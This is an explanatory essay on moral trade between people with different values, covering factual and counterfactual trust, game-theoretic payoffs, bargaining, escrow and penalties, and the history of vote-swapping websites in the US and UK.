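# Trust and Counterfactual Uncertainty in Trades Between People With Different Values

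## How people with different values can trade, and what they must trust

Moral trade is an exchange between people who disagree about what is right or what matters. Each agrees to do something the other cares about, and each judges the outcome better than no deal. The idea comes from moral philosophy, though most of the tools for analyzing it come from economics and game theory. Each person must trust that the other will do what they promised and would not have done it without the deal.

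The philosopher Toby Ord named the practice and gave its standard example in *Moral Trade* (2015). Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the modern meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that work in poor countries. Paul is a contractualist. Roughly, he thinks morality consists of principles people could justify to one another, and he does not think animals count. He likes many vegetarian dishes but mostly eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. Each finds the other slightly frustrating, so they agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how well they are keeping to it.

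Paul would never give up meat for the sake of animals. But under the deal, Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty if he does, and he thinks that is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not give 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. She gives more under the deal because Paul becomes vegetarian in return, which roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

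Victoria and Paul have fairly compatible views, since he is indifferent to her cause and she has some sympathy for his. Ord's other pair have opposing views. Rebecca defends the right to bear arms and plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity. Her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity campaigning on the other side of the same bill. An onlooker points out that the two donations will cancel out, and that they could both give the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. Each would rather give their own $1,000 to their side of the gun campaign than to Oxfam. But both prefer $2,000 going to Oxfam to two donations that cancel out, so they agree.

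The two planned donations need not be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each person could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, leaving him $9,000 for gun control. They also need not agree on which campaign uses money more effectively. Suppose each thinks their own side is twice as effective as the other. Each would then value the pair of $1,000 donations to the campaigns as a net $500 for their own side, compared with $2,000 for Oxfam. By Ord's reckoning, they should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

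By 2008, Ord had proposed that opposing charities take some of the money that would cancel out and give it to a cause both sides support. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, quoted the proposal and wondered why nothing like it had become common. He offered five guesses, including that each side overrates its own effectiveness and that some people give to political causes to show which side they are on. He did not list distrust, which Ord considers the major practical obstacle to moral trade.

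### The default and the surplus

Ord defines moral trade as "Trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." He calls it pure when both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, she would gain morally and the stranger would gain money, so the trade would be mixed. Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade, even if they disagree about ethics, because their different needs make the swap possible.

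In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord does, requiring each party to care how the other behaves. When a Jewish and a Christian colleague cover each other's shifts on their holy days, both gain morally, but neither wants to change which holy days the other observes. Pelc counts this as conventional trade, while Ord's wording appears to include it as moral trade. Ord's two examples satisfy both definitions.

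Whether a deal is good depends on the default, which is what the parties would do if they did not trade. As an invented example, suppose that $1,000 for gun rights is worth 10 points by Rebecca's values and minus 10 by Christopher's. The reverse is true of $1,000 for gun control, and both value $1,000 for Oxfam at 4 points.

| What they do | Rebecca's score | Christopher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives $1,000 to their own campaign (the default) | 0 | 0 |
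| Each gives $500 to their own campaign and $500 to Oxfam | 4 | 4 |
| Each gives $1,000 to Oxfam | 8 | 8 |
| Rebecca gives $1,000 to gun rights, Christopher gives $1,000 to Oxfam | 14 | −6 |
| Rebecca gives $1,000 to Oxfam, Christopher gives $1,000 to gun control | −6 | 14 |

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off, by that party's own values, and leaves nobody worse off. Splitting the money is a Pareto improvement on the default, and giving all of it to Oxfam is a larger one. A party's surplus is how much better the deal is than the default on that party's own scale, so the full Oxfam deal gives Rebecca and Christopher a surplus of 8 each. These two numbers are on different scales, and the argument doesn't require comparing them. Rebecca would like the fourth row best, but Christopher would refuse it because he does better with no deal.

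Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) uses an example of two people who care what the other reads. As Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) recounts the case, Prude wants nobody to read a certain pornographic book but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Both therefore prefer Prude alone reading it to Lewd alone reading it. Sen used the case to argue that pursuing what everyone prefers can lead to an illiberal result. A trade between them also has a practical problem, because once Lewd gives up the book, he has to rely on Prude to read it.

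### Two kinds of trust

Ord uses *factual trust* to mean confidence that the other party is doing, and will do, what it promised. Ordinary shopping needs it too. A customer may wonder whether the apples will go bad early, and the greengrocer may wonder whether the banknote is genuine. But the customer can inspect the fruit, the exchange takes only a minute, and custom prevents most of the remaining problems. Ord notes that the police would be little help if a greengrocer kept a dollar of someone's change, yet people shop without worrying about it. Victoria has more difficulty checking that Paul is keeping his promise, because it covers every meal he eats while the deal lasts and she is present at few of them.

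*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other party would not have done the promised act without the trade. An act that happens only because of the trade is *additional*. A greengrocer's customer hardly needs this trust, since the shop would almost certainly not have given the vegetables away. Jeff Kaufman (2014) makes the same point about a shop selling milk in *Counterfactual Trust*, an early account he wrote after hearing Ord speak. But Victoria needs Paul's vegetarianism to be additional, and Paul needs the same of her donations. She can ask to see what he eats, but nobody can observe what he would have eaten in a year without the deal.

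One kind of trust can be justified when the other isn't. Suppose Christopher had privately lost interest in the gun bill and was going to give his $1,000 to Oxfam whatever Rebecca did. He makes the deal and sends Oxfam the money as promised, so Rebecca's factual trust was well placed. But without the deal, she would have got the outcome in the fourth row of the table, where her donation to gun rights goes unopposed and Oxfam also gets Christopher's money. That outcome was worth 14 to her, and the deal gives her only 8. She gave up her gun rights donation in return for an Oxfam donation that Christopher would have made anyway, and the receipts would look the same if the trade had been a good one.

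This can happen even if Paul honestly believes that he would have gone on eating meat, because he may be wrong. Ord remarks that people find it hard to establish even their own counterfactuals. Paul, for example, might be fairly sure he was not about to become a vegetarian this year but have no idea about later years. Kaufman's *Ethics Trading* (2015) describes the same difficulty in a trade he made with a vegan friend who missed cheese. When Kaufman passed up meat he would otherwise have eaten, the friend ate some cheese. Both were happy with the arrangement and neither suspected the other of cheating, but Kaufman writes that the biggest question was how they could know what meat he would have eaten otherwise.

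Friends are unlikely to want to deceive each other, so Victoria can take Paul's word about his diet. Friendship has a mixed effect on the problem of knowing what he would have done without the trade. Friends tend to want what the other wants, and Ord thinks this is one reason why even ordinary trade between them can be awkward, since a friend with a garden might well have given the fruit away for nothing. Similarly, Paul might have given up meat one day without a trade, because it mattered so much to Victoria. But a friend's sincere guess about what they would have done is more trustworthy than a stranger's.

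### Promise-keeping as a prisoner's dilemma

The problem of factual trust has a well-known form in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example involving a trade. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Both gain if they swap, but each does better by keeping their own cap, whether or not the other hands theirs over.

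Rebecca and Christopher face the same choice if each donates privately, cannot check on the other, and does not expect to deal with the other again. Game theorists call this the one-shot version. Defecting here means accepting the other's side of the deal without keeping one's own, by sending the $1,000 to the gun campaign after all. The scores are the same as in the earlier table, with Rebecca's first in each cell.

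| | Christopher keeps the deal | Christopher defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rebecca keeps the deal** | 8, 8 | −6, 14 |
| **Rebecca defects** | 14, −6 | 0, 0 |

If Christopher keeps the deal, Rebecca scores 14 by defecting and 8 by keeping it. If he defects, she scores 0 by defecting and −6 by keeping it. Defecting is better for her in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for him. So both defect and end up at the default of 0 each, when they could have had 8 each. The dilemma arises whenever each player ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: defecting alone, both cooperating, both defecting, cooperating alone.

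Good intentions on both sides don't remove the dilemma, because it depends only on how the players rank the outcomes, however unselfish their goals. Christopher would gain nothing for himself by breaking his word, but he would do it to reduce gun deaths, which he sees as a strong reason.

Pelc writes down a general version for a Democrat and a Republican who each have $100 to give either to their own party or to the upkeep of public parks. The Democrat's payoff is

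U = γD − γR + α(200 − D − R)

Here D and R are the dollars that go to the Democratic and Republican parties, γ is the strength of the Democrat's partisan feeling, and α is the value the Democrat puts on a dollar for the parks. If both give everything to their parties, U is zero. If both keep the deal, U is 200α, a gain for anyone who cares about parks at all. But each dollar that the Democrat quietly moves back to the party changes U by γ − α, whatever the Republican does, so anyone who values a party dollar more than a park dollar is tempted to cheat. In these equations, stronger partisan feeling increases that temptation but doesn't change the gain from a deal that both sides keep.

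Pelc also asked people whether they would accept such deals, in two surveys of about 4,300 Americans in total during the 2024 presidential campaign. In the first, 86 percent accepted an imaginary deal to redirect a $100 party donation to a charity, and 73 percent accepted the equivalent deal between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. Pelc ran the second in the last days of the campaign and designed the deal to be less appealing, and 83 percent accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78 percent versus 88 percent). No real money was at stake, so the results are better evidence that people do not find such deals repugnant than that they would go through with them.

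Respondents to the first survey also chose their main reason to hesitate from a list. Of the 1,122 people who considered the party deal, 305 said they did not trust the other person to keep their end of it, as did 256 of the 1,122 who considered the abortion deal. No other worry on the list was chosen as often, although more people chose "none of the above". The list did not include the fear that the other person would have given to the charity anyway. Respondents had little reason to think of it, because the scenario stated that the other person intended to give to the opposing cause, an assurance that real trading partners don't get.

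The payoff table has the same limitation because it assumes both players know what each would do without the trade, and models only whether they will keep their word. If Christopher would have given to Oxfam anyway, he and Rebecca were never in a prisoner's dilemma, and a device that forced him to keep his promise would do nothing for her.

Ord thinks that neither trust problem differs in principle from those of regular trade, but that in practice both "can be much more difficult to overcome." That leaves room for exceptions, since some ordinary services also run for years out of the buyer's sight, and two legislators who swap votes need to trust each other only until both have voted. Still, he thinks factual trust is likely to be a greater problem in moral trade, because deals like Victoria and Paul's are ongoing. He also considers counterfactual trust a big problem, because in most regular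 trade there is little doubt that the seller needs to be paid. A greengrocer has no reason to give away vegetables, but Paul already enjoys vegetarian food and makes sacrifices for strangers, so he might plausibly have given up meat without being paid.

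## When a trade is worth making

The trade can be worth making even if Victoria isn't certain that Paul would have gone on eating meat, as long as the chance that he would have stopped anyway is low enough given what she gives up and what she gets from the deal.

Let f be the chance that Paul is vegetarian for the year if they make the deal, and g the chance that he would have been vegetarian without it. Let v be the value Victoria puts on his vegetarian year. Let c be the net cost of her own promise, meaning what she gives up minus any good she sees in it. With the deal, she can expect fv − c. Without it, she can expect gv and pays nothing. So she gains from the deal if

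(f − g)v > c

High factual trust means a high f, and high counterfactual trust means a low g. The difference f − g is how much the deal changes the chance that Paul is vegetarian, which is all that Victoria gets for her money.

Some invented numbers show how the condition works. Victoria earns $50,000, so 1 percent is $500. She already gives $100, so the deal costs her $400 more. A vegetarian year from Paul is worth $800 to her, and she is 90 percent confident he will keep his promise. If g is 0.1, the deal is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × $800 = $640 to her, and she gains $240 after subtracting the $400. If g is 0.5, the deal is worth $320 and she loses $80. She breaks even when g is 0.4.

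| Chance Paul acts under the deal (f) | Chance he would have acted anyway (g) | Victoria's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | $400 |
| 0.9 | 0 | $320 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | $320 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $240 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | $0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −$80 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −$80 |

Each percentage point of doubt costs Victoria $8, whether she doubts that Paul will keep his promise or suspects he would have been vegetarian without the trade. Rearranging the inequality gives (1 − f) + g < 1 − c/v. The left side adds the two doubts, and the trade is worth making only if their sum is below the limit on the right. Here the limit is 50 percentage points, because Victoria values Paul's vegetarian year at twice what she pays for it. If she valued it at only 10 percent more than she pays, the limit would be about 9 points.

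These calculations assume that Victoria pays the full $400 even if Paul goes back to eating meat. If she could pay only when he kept his promise, her gain would be f(v − c) − gv. Lowering f by one percentage point would then reduce her gain by $4 instead of $8, because she would keep her money whenever he failed. Raising g by one point would still reduce it by $8, because she could still end up paying for something she would have got for free.

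The two chances also tend to rise together. Paul likes vegetarian food, which makes him more likely to keep his promise (f) and more likely to have given up meat without the deal (g). If his tastes raise f and g equally, Victoria's gain stays the same. But if she was already almost sure he would keep his promise, f can rise only a little, so his tastes mostly raise g and make the deal less attractive to her.

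Paul has a matching inequality in which f and g describe Victoria. He is buying only the extra $400, since she would have given the first $100 anyway. Suppose the extra $400 is worth $400 to him, he puts f at 0.95 and g at 0.2, and he considers a year without meat a $200 inconvenience. He gains 0.75 × $400 − $200 = $100. If he thought g was 0.45 or more, he would have no reason to agree, and Victoria would miss out on her gain too. Both inequalities must hold, and each depends on what the buyer believes. Paul may know that he would never have given up meat without the trade, but if Victoria thinks there is a one-half chance that he would have, she will turn down a deal that would have benefited them both.

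### When no single option suits both

Sometimes two people could achieve more together, but neither wants to join the other's project. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on a project of their own. They would get much more done as a team, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable, so each would consider helping with it slightly worse than working alone.

Suppose the two people, Ana and Ben, score the options as follows. For the last row, we assume that every $100 Ana moves from her favorite charity to Ben's lowers her score by 1 point and raises his by 2.

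| What they do | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone (the default) | 10 | 10 |
| Both work on Ana's project | 22 | 8 |
| Both work on Ben's project | 8 | 22 |
| They alternate, or toss a fair coin (average score) | 15 | 15 |
| Both work on Ana's project, and Ana moves $400 to Ben's charity | 18 | 16 |

Ben would refuse the second row and Ana would refuse the third. If the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns and average 15 each. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin. A biased coin also works, as long as the chance of choosing Ana's project is between one in seven and six in seven, because both then have an expected score above 10.

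Ord's other solution is a side payment from the person whose project they choose to the other person. To keep the trade purely moral, he has that person pay by redirecting some of their charitable donations to the other's charity. He finds that side payments usually beat lotteries. In this example, Ben gains one point for each point Ana loses when her project is made less likely, but two for each point she loses by redirecting her donations. If the donation rate had favored Ana instead, they could have worked on Ben's project and had him redirect money to her charity.

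Alternating requires one person to go first. If Ben helps Ana this Sunday, he gives up 2 points (c) and relies on her to help him next Sunday, which would be worth 12 more points to him than working alone (v). He gains from going first if f − g is more than one in six. He can stop the first time she doesn't help, so he never risks much. But the longer the arrangement lasts, the harder it is to guess what each would have done without it.

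A lottery depends more on a single promise. Once Ana wins the coin toss, Ben can score 8 by helping her or 10 by going home. If he goes home whenever he loses but Ana always honors the result, she scores 10 half the time and 8 the other half, so her average is 9, which is worse than if they had never tossed the coin.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in disputes between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon considers whether states fight because some issues cannot be divided, such as which prince should sit on a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing than others, partly because states could make side payments, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots.

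Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that there is always a lottery both states would prefer to war. If one state has a 60 percent chance of winning a territory by fighting, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, then war is worth 48 percent of the original value to that state and 32 percent to its rival. Drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 60 and 40 percent. But the loser may not accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can still go to court. The states must also agree on the odds, which requires them to agree on what would happen if they fought.

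A side payment is easier to check. Ana can send Ben's charity the $400 before Sunday and show him the receipt. But the receipt doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Kaufman warns in *Counterfactual Trust* that someone who agrees to do a favor in return for a donation to a leading charity may be getting a donation the other person already planned to make.

Taking turns and drawing lots have the same weakness, because Ben might have helped Ana without a deal.

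### Dividing the surplus

A deal can benefit both sides and still give one of them very little. Tomasik illustrates this with a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. In his scenario, the two sides race to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so with even odds each has an expected score of 50.

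The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60, which is 10 more than fighting. Both sides gain because each can satisfy its most important concerns first, and these only partly conflict.

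Some groups would still prefer to fight. Tomasik imagines one for which doubling its resources makes the outcome four times as good. To that group, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. He thinks such groups are rare. Most people dislike risk, which makes a guaranteed compromise more attractive to them.

Tomasik then gives the ecologists an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent. By default, they can now expect 80 and 20. He assumes that if the welfarists get a score of W, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − W²/100. Many divisions on this curve beat the default for both sides, so they need some way to choose one. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the division that gives the largest product when the two surpluses are multiplied together. These are some of the divisions Tomasik calculates:

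| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Welfarists' surplus | Ecologists' surplus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 94.24 | 4 | 14.24 | 56.96 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44 | 80.64 | 24 | 0.64 | 15.36 |

The product of the surpluses is largest when the welfarists score about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the rule never picks such a division when both could gain. Doubling all the numbers on one side's scale doubles every product, so the same division still has the largest product. The rule therefore works even if nobody can compare the ecologists' points with the welfarists'.

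The result still favors the stronger side, which gets most of what it wants because it would probably have won. Tomasik accepts this as unavoidable. He also notes that this rule is one of several, and that real bargainers could settle on any of the resulting divisions. If one side insists on its share, the other can only accept what remains or lose the deal.

The ecologists' surplus is only about 8, so even a small risk of betrayal can make the trade a bad choice for them. If a betrayed side ends up with nothing, the ecologists must be at least 90 percent sure that the welfarists will keep the deal. Otherwise they do better by fighting, which gives them an expected 80. The welfarists would gain even if they were only 60 percent sure of the ecologists, because they get 34 if the deal is kept, compared with a default of 20.

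Mistakes about the default are just as damaging. If the ecologists really had a 90 percent chance of winning, the compromise would leave them slightly worse off than fighting. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If the ecologists put their chances at 92 percent and the welfarists put theirs at 30 percent, no division on Tomasik's curve would satisfy both. Tomasik suggests that disagreement over who would win may be one reason animals fight instead of dividing the prize according to their chances.

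### Two teams and a shared project

Pete Rowlett, who has written several online posts about moral trade, applied similar reasoning to charitable grants in a spreadsheet, the *moral trade surplus calculator*. In his first case, one grant-making team focuses on animals and the other on people. Suppose each has $1 million. The animal team's first choice is a campaign to make the chicken producer Perdue switch to a slower-growing breed, and the human team's is insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria. Neither team sees any value in the other's first choice.

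Both teams see some value in a third project, a similar campaign aimed at the meat company JBS. The animal team rates it at 92 percent of the value of its favorite project, and the human team rates it at 12 percent of the value of its own favorite. The human team sees some value in it because slower-growing chickens need fewer antibiotics, and heavy antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria. The campaign costs $1 million, and neither team would pay for it alone.

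They can still pay for it together. The animal team gains if it pays less than $920,000, and the human team gains if it pays less than $120,000. So a deal is possible if the animal team pays between $880,000 and $920,000 and the human team pays the rest. If they settle on $900,000 and $100,000, each has money left for its favorite project and does 2 percent better than its default.

The second case has a much larger surplus. The shared project is now the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, and both teams rate it at 95 percent of their favorite. Either team could pay anything from 5 to 95 percent of the cost. If they split it evenly, each gains 45 percent. In both cases, the total surplus is the sum of the two ratings minus 1, which the teams then divide. (Each team would pay less if it could convince the other that its rating was lower.)

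The calculator's percentages assume that both defaults are certain. In the JBS case, the human team pays $100,000 for something worth $120,000 to it. The team should refuse if there is more than a one in six chance that the animal team would have funded the whole campaign anyway. In the Good Food Institute case, the human team pays $500,000 for something worth $950,000 to it, so it can accept a chance of up to 47 percent.

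But a team that rates a project at 95 percent of its favorite might easily have chosen it without a deal, for example if the evidence had changed slightly or its favorite had already raised enough money. In this model, the surplus is large only when ratings are high, and high ratings make it harder to be sure what each team would have chosen without a deal. The 45 percent gain is therefore less certain than it looks, unless each team has a record of funding its first choice.

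### A checklist

Someone considering a trade can check five conditions.

1. The two sides have different priorities. Pelc gives the example of a vegetarian who doesn't mind what software she uses and an advocate of open-source software who doesn't mind what he eats. They don't have to disagree about what is good, because a difference in strength of feeling is enough. Norway and Brazil may both value the Amazon rainforest, but Norway will pay to protect land that Brazilian farmers would otherwise clear. Pelc argues that political polarization makes such trades harder to find, since more and more issues divide people along party lines.

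2. Acting for the other side costs little compared with what each gets back. Indifference helps here, but it also makes the default harder to predict. If the vegetarian doesn't care which software she uses, she might have switched to an open-source program anyway because it was free.

3. Each side can estimate the other's default. Ord thinks this is easiest over a fairly short period, such as a year. Suppose Victoria puts g at 0.1 for the first year and adds 0.1 for each year after that. Her yearly gains would be $240, $160, $80, $0 and then a loss of $80, so she would do better with a three-year deal than a five-year one.

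4. Each side can check the other's performance at a reasonable cost. If checking on Paul costs Victoria $50 a year and raises f from 0.9 to 0.95, she spends $50 to gain $40 and should not bother.

5. For both sides, the surplus is larger than the doubt. Neither needs an exact figure for g. If Victoria thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, with no value more likely than another, she can use the average of 0.3 and expect to gain $80. She would still lose money if the true figure were above 0.4, so she should accept only if she can live with that risk.

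## Making sure each side does what it promised

Victoria has little chance of noticing if Paul breaks his promise. She doesn't see most of his meals, and the benefits of his diet go to animals, which can't tell her if he eats meat. Charities can't be relied on to report broken promises either. If Christopher never sends his $1,000 to Oxfam, Oxfam won't complain, because it never knew about the promise.

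Victoria's promise is much easier to check, because the charity sends her a receipt for her donation and she can show it to Paul. Ord suggests that trading partners ask to see each other's donation receipts at the end of the tax year. Paul has nothing similar to show her. His grocery bills would leave out meals at restaurants or with friends, and they wouldn't show who ate the food.

Employers have the same difficulty with work they can't watch. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), observed that people often base the deal on something they can see instead. A company that can't measure a salesman's effort, for example, pays him a commission on sales. Sometimes the parties judge the whole by a few samples. Victoria could judge Paul by the lunches they eat together, but he would know which meals counted, so she would learn little about his other meals.

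A receipt can confirm one part of a promise and leave another unchecked. Christopher promised to give $1,000 to Oxfam and to keep that $1,000 away from the gun control campaign. His Oxfam receipt proves the donation, but he could still send the campaign another $1,000 from his savings. Rebecca might catch this by checking his bank statements, unless he paid in cash or through a relative, but few coworkers would agree to such an audit over $1,000.

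### Small steps and intermediaries

Suppose two people each agree to send $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever goes second will be tempted to keep their money, so neither wants to go first. Schelling proposes that they split the donations into many small ones and take turns. Each then risks only one small donation at a time, and either can stop as soon as the other does.

Rebecca and Christopher could each make ten payments of $100, taking turns. On the earlier scale, each $1,000 is worth 10 points if it goes to one's own campaign, −10 if it goes to the other side's and 4 if it goes to Oxfam. If Rebecca sends Oxfam the full $1,000 and Christopher then backs out, she scores −6. If she has sent only $100 when he backs out, she can still give the other $900 to gun rights, and she scores −0.6. Christopher would score 1.4 by backing out after her first payment, compared with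 8 for completing the deal.

The last payment is the weak point. Once Rebecca has sent her tenth $100, Christopher has no later payments from her to lose, and he gains 0.6 points by giving his last $100 to gun control. If she expects this, she may hold back her tenth payment, which gives him a reason to hold back his ninth, and so on back to the first. In practice, many people would not break their word to a coworker for so little.

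Splitting a trade into small steps doesn't help much when nobody can check whether each step was taken. Paul could give up meat one week at a time while Victoria gave about $8 a week to fight poverty, but she would still have to find out what he ate each week.

Rebecca and Christopher could avoid having one of them pay first by each handing $1,000 to someone they both trust, such as the onlooker who suggested their deal. Once she has both payments, she sends $2,000 to Oxfam. If only one of them pays, she returns the money. That way, neither can back out after seeing the other pay. They have to trust her with the money, and she can't stop Christopher from making a separate donation to gun control. The arrangement also doesn't work for a promise to eat vegetarian meals for a year, which can't be handed to her in advance.

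### Penalties and escrow

The law can make a promise more believable. Schelling points out that companies benefit from the right to be sued, since few people would lend money to a business they couldn't take to court. Ord accepts that the law couldn't force Paul to change his diet, just as it doesn't force actors to make films. But an actor who breaks a contract risks having to pay damages, and a moral trade could work the same way.

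A lawsuit would still be a poor remedy for Victoria. It would probably cost more than the $400 a year she pays under the deal, and she would need evidence of what Paul ate. She could also win and still collect nothing if he had no money.

Escrow avoids the problem of collecting money from someone who breaks the deal. Each side deposits money with a third party, who returns it if that side keeps the deal. Ord notes that a large enough deposit can give people a reason to be honest even when cheating is hard to detect.

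Let S be the stake, d the chance that someone who breaks the promise loses it, and b what they save by breaking it. On average, a cheat saves b and loses dS, so keeping the promise pays if

dS > b

Suppose Paul and Victoria make a two-year deal. Paul considers each year without meat a $200 inconvenience, so he would save $400 by breaking his promise. If Victoria has a 20 percent chance of catching him, his stake must be above $2,000. If she could catch him half the time, anything above $800 would do. With a 1 percent chance, he would have to deposit more than $40,000. (A smaller stake might work if he particularly dislikes the risk of a large loss, or would feel guilty about cheating.)

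The deposit needed to deter cheating also depends on who gets the money if it is forfeited. Christopher gains 6 points by breaking his deal with Rebecca if she keeps it. Suppose he has a 20 percent chance of being caught and would otherwise spend his stake on gun control. If the stake would go to Oxfam, he needs to deposit more than $5,000, because each $1,000 he forfeits loses him only 6 points. If it would go to the gun rights campaign, each $1,000 loses him 20 points, so he needs to deposit more than $1,500. Either way, Rebecca is glad the money won't go to gun control, so she shouldn't decide whether he cheated.

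An honest person can lose the stake too. Someone might see Paul eating a plant-based burger and report him. Let e be the chance that he loses his stake even though he kept his promise. Cheating now raises his risk only from e to d, so the condition becomes

(d − e)S > b

His expected loss if he stays honest is eS. The table shows what happens in the two-year deal if d stays at 20 percent.

| Chance that an honest Paul loses his stake (e) | Stake must be above | His expected loss at that stake |
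|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $2,667 | $133 |
| 10% | $4,000 | $400 |
| 15% | $8,000 | $1,200 |

By the earlier estimate, the trade is worth $100 a year to Paul, or $200 over two years. A 5 percent chance of a false accusation would reduce that by two-thirds, and at 10 percent he would refuse the deal. If honest people and cheats were equally likely to lose their stakes, no stake, however large, would deter cheating.

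Better evidence helps more than a bigger deposit. If Victoria could raise d to 50 percent while keeping e at 5 percent, a deposit of about $900 would be enough, and Paul's expected loss if he kept his promise would fall to about $45. They should also agree beforehand on what counts as breaking the promise, such as whether eating soup made with chicken stock would count. Schelling accepts that such limits may have to be arbitrary.

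### Vote swapping

According to Ord, the best-known moral trades are exchanges of votes. Among ordinary voters, they have gone ahead with almost none of these protections.

In the 2000 US presidential election, many supporters of the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, preferred the Democrat, Al Gore, to the Republican, George W. Bush. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes there, so voting for Nader in a closely divided state such as Florida risked helping Bush, while voting for Gore in Texas had almost no chance of affecting the result. A Nader supporter in Florida could therefore agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Texas voted for Nader. Gore would gain a vote where he needed it, and Nader's national total would stay the same, which mattered to his supporters because his party needed 5 percent of the national vote to qualify for federal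 funding.

Nader Trader and several other websites helped such voters find each other. One of them, voteswap2000.com, matched 5,041 people in the four days before California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution. Its owners then shut down the matching service, and the owners of a similar site did the same. The Daily Universe's *Citizens trade votes online* (2004) puts the number of people who registered across all the sites at 36,000.

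The journalist Scott Duke Harris, in *I'll Vote Yours, You Vote Mine* (2004), cites a post-election survey that counted more than 15,000 partnerships. About 1,400 Nader supporters in Florida, which Bush won by 537 votes, had agreed to swap, but nobody knows how many kept their promises.

In 2004, a new site called VotePair registered 21,992 people but formed only 2,659 pairs. More than a third of its users lived in Utah, a safe Republican state, and Harris reports that the site struggled to attract voters in swing states.

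The dispute with California ended in 2007, when a federal appeals court ruled that Jones had violated the First Amendment right to free speech. In *Porter v. Bowen*, Judge Raymond Fisher (2007) took seriously the risk that people could lie about where they lived, use several email addresses to trade the same vote more than once, or lie about how they meant to vote. But California had no evidence that anyone had done so. The sites had also warned their users, and anyone who wanted to cheat had to write to each victim separately.

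The lack of complaints is weak evidence of honesty, since a swapper whose partner cheated had no way to find out. Fisher also suggested that sites could ask for a driver's license or voter registration number. That might stop people from lying about their state or trading the same vote twice, but it wouldn't reveal who they voted for.

Demos, which helped represent the websites' owners, reports in its statement *Victory for Internet Political Speech* that the court later refused to rehear the case. The ruling protects swaps made "honestly and without money changing hands," so swappers who use cash deposits to secure their promises might lose that protection.

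A deposit would do little good anyway, because the secret ballot makes cheating almost impossible to detect. American voter files can show whether someone voted, but not for whom. Swappers can't divide a vote into small steps or leave it with an intermediary either. Schelling notes that someone buying votes can get around the secrecy by paying only if the candidate wins. This wouldn't help a swapper, since one partner's vote has almost no effect on the result. The secrecy is there to stop employers or landlords from checking whether people voted as they were told, which makes threats and bribes less effective.

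Voters in Britain have used a site called Swap My Vote to trade votes. A Labour supporter in a safe seat might vote Green in return for a Green supporter's Labour vote in a close contest with the Conservatives. *Vote swaps*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes a 2017 swap made through the site, in which a marketing manager voted Liberal Democrat in Cheltenham in exchange for a Labour vote in Portsmouth.

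Just before the 2024 election, Swap My Vote's founder, Tom de Grunwald, said thousands of people were taking part. Byline Times' *Tens of Thousands Expected to ‘Vote Swap’* (2024) predicted a much larger number, but neither figure is a count of completed swaps. Swap My Vote's *General Election 2024 is a wrap!* explains that the site has since closed until the next UK elections.

Swap My Vote's safeguards mostly check that a partner is real. Its *FAQ* says that every user must verify a mobile phone number and that partners can contact each other. On election day, each partner gets a link to tell the other that they have voted. The site asks people not to photograph their ballots and leaves it to them to trust their partners. De Grunwald told The Independent that nobody can check how a partner votes. Most people swap with someone on their own side of politics, which gives them less reason to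 cheat.

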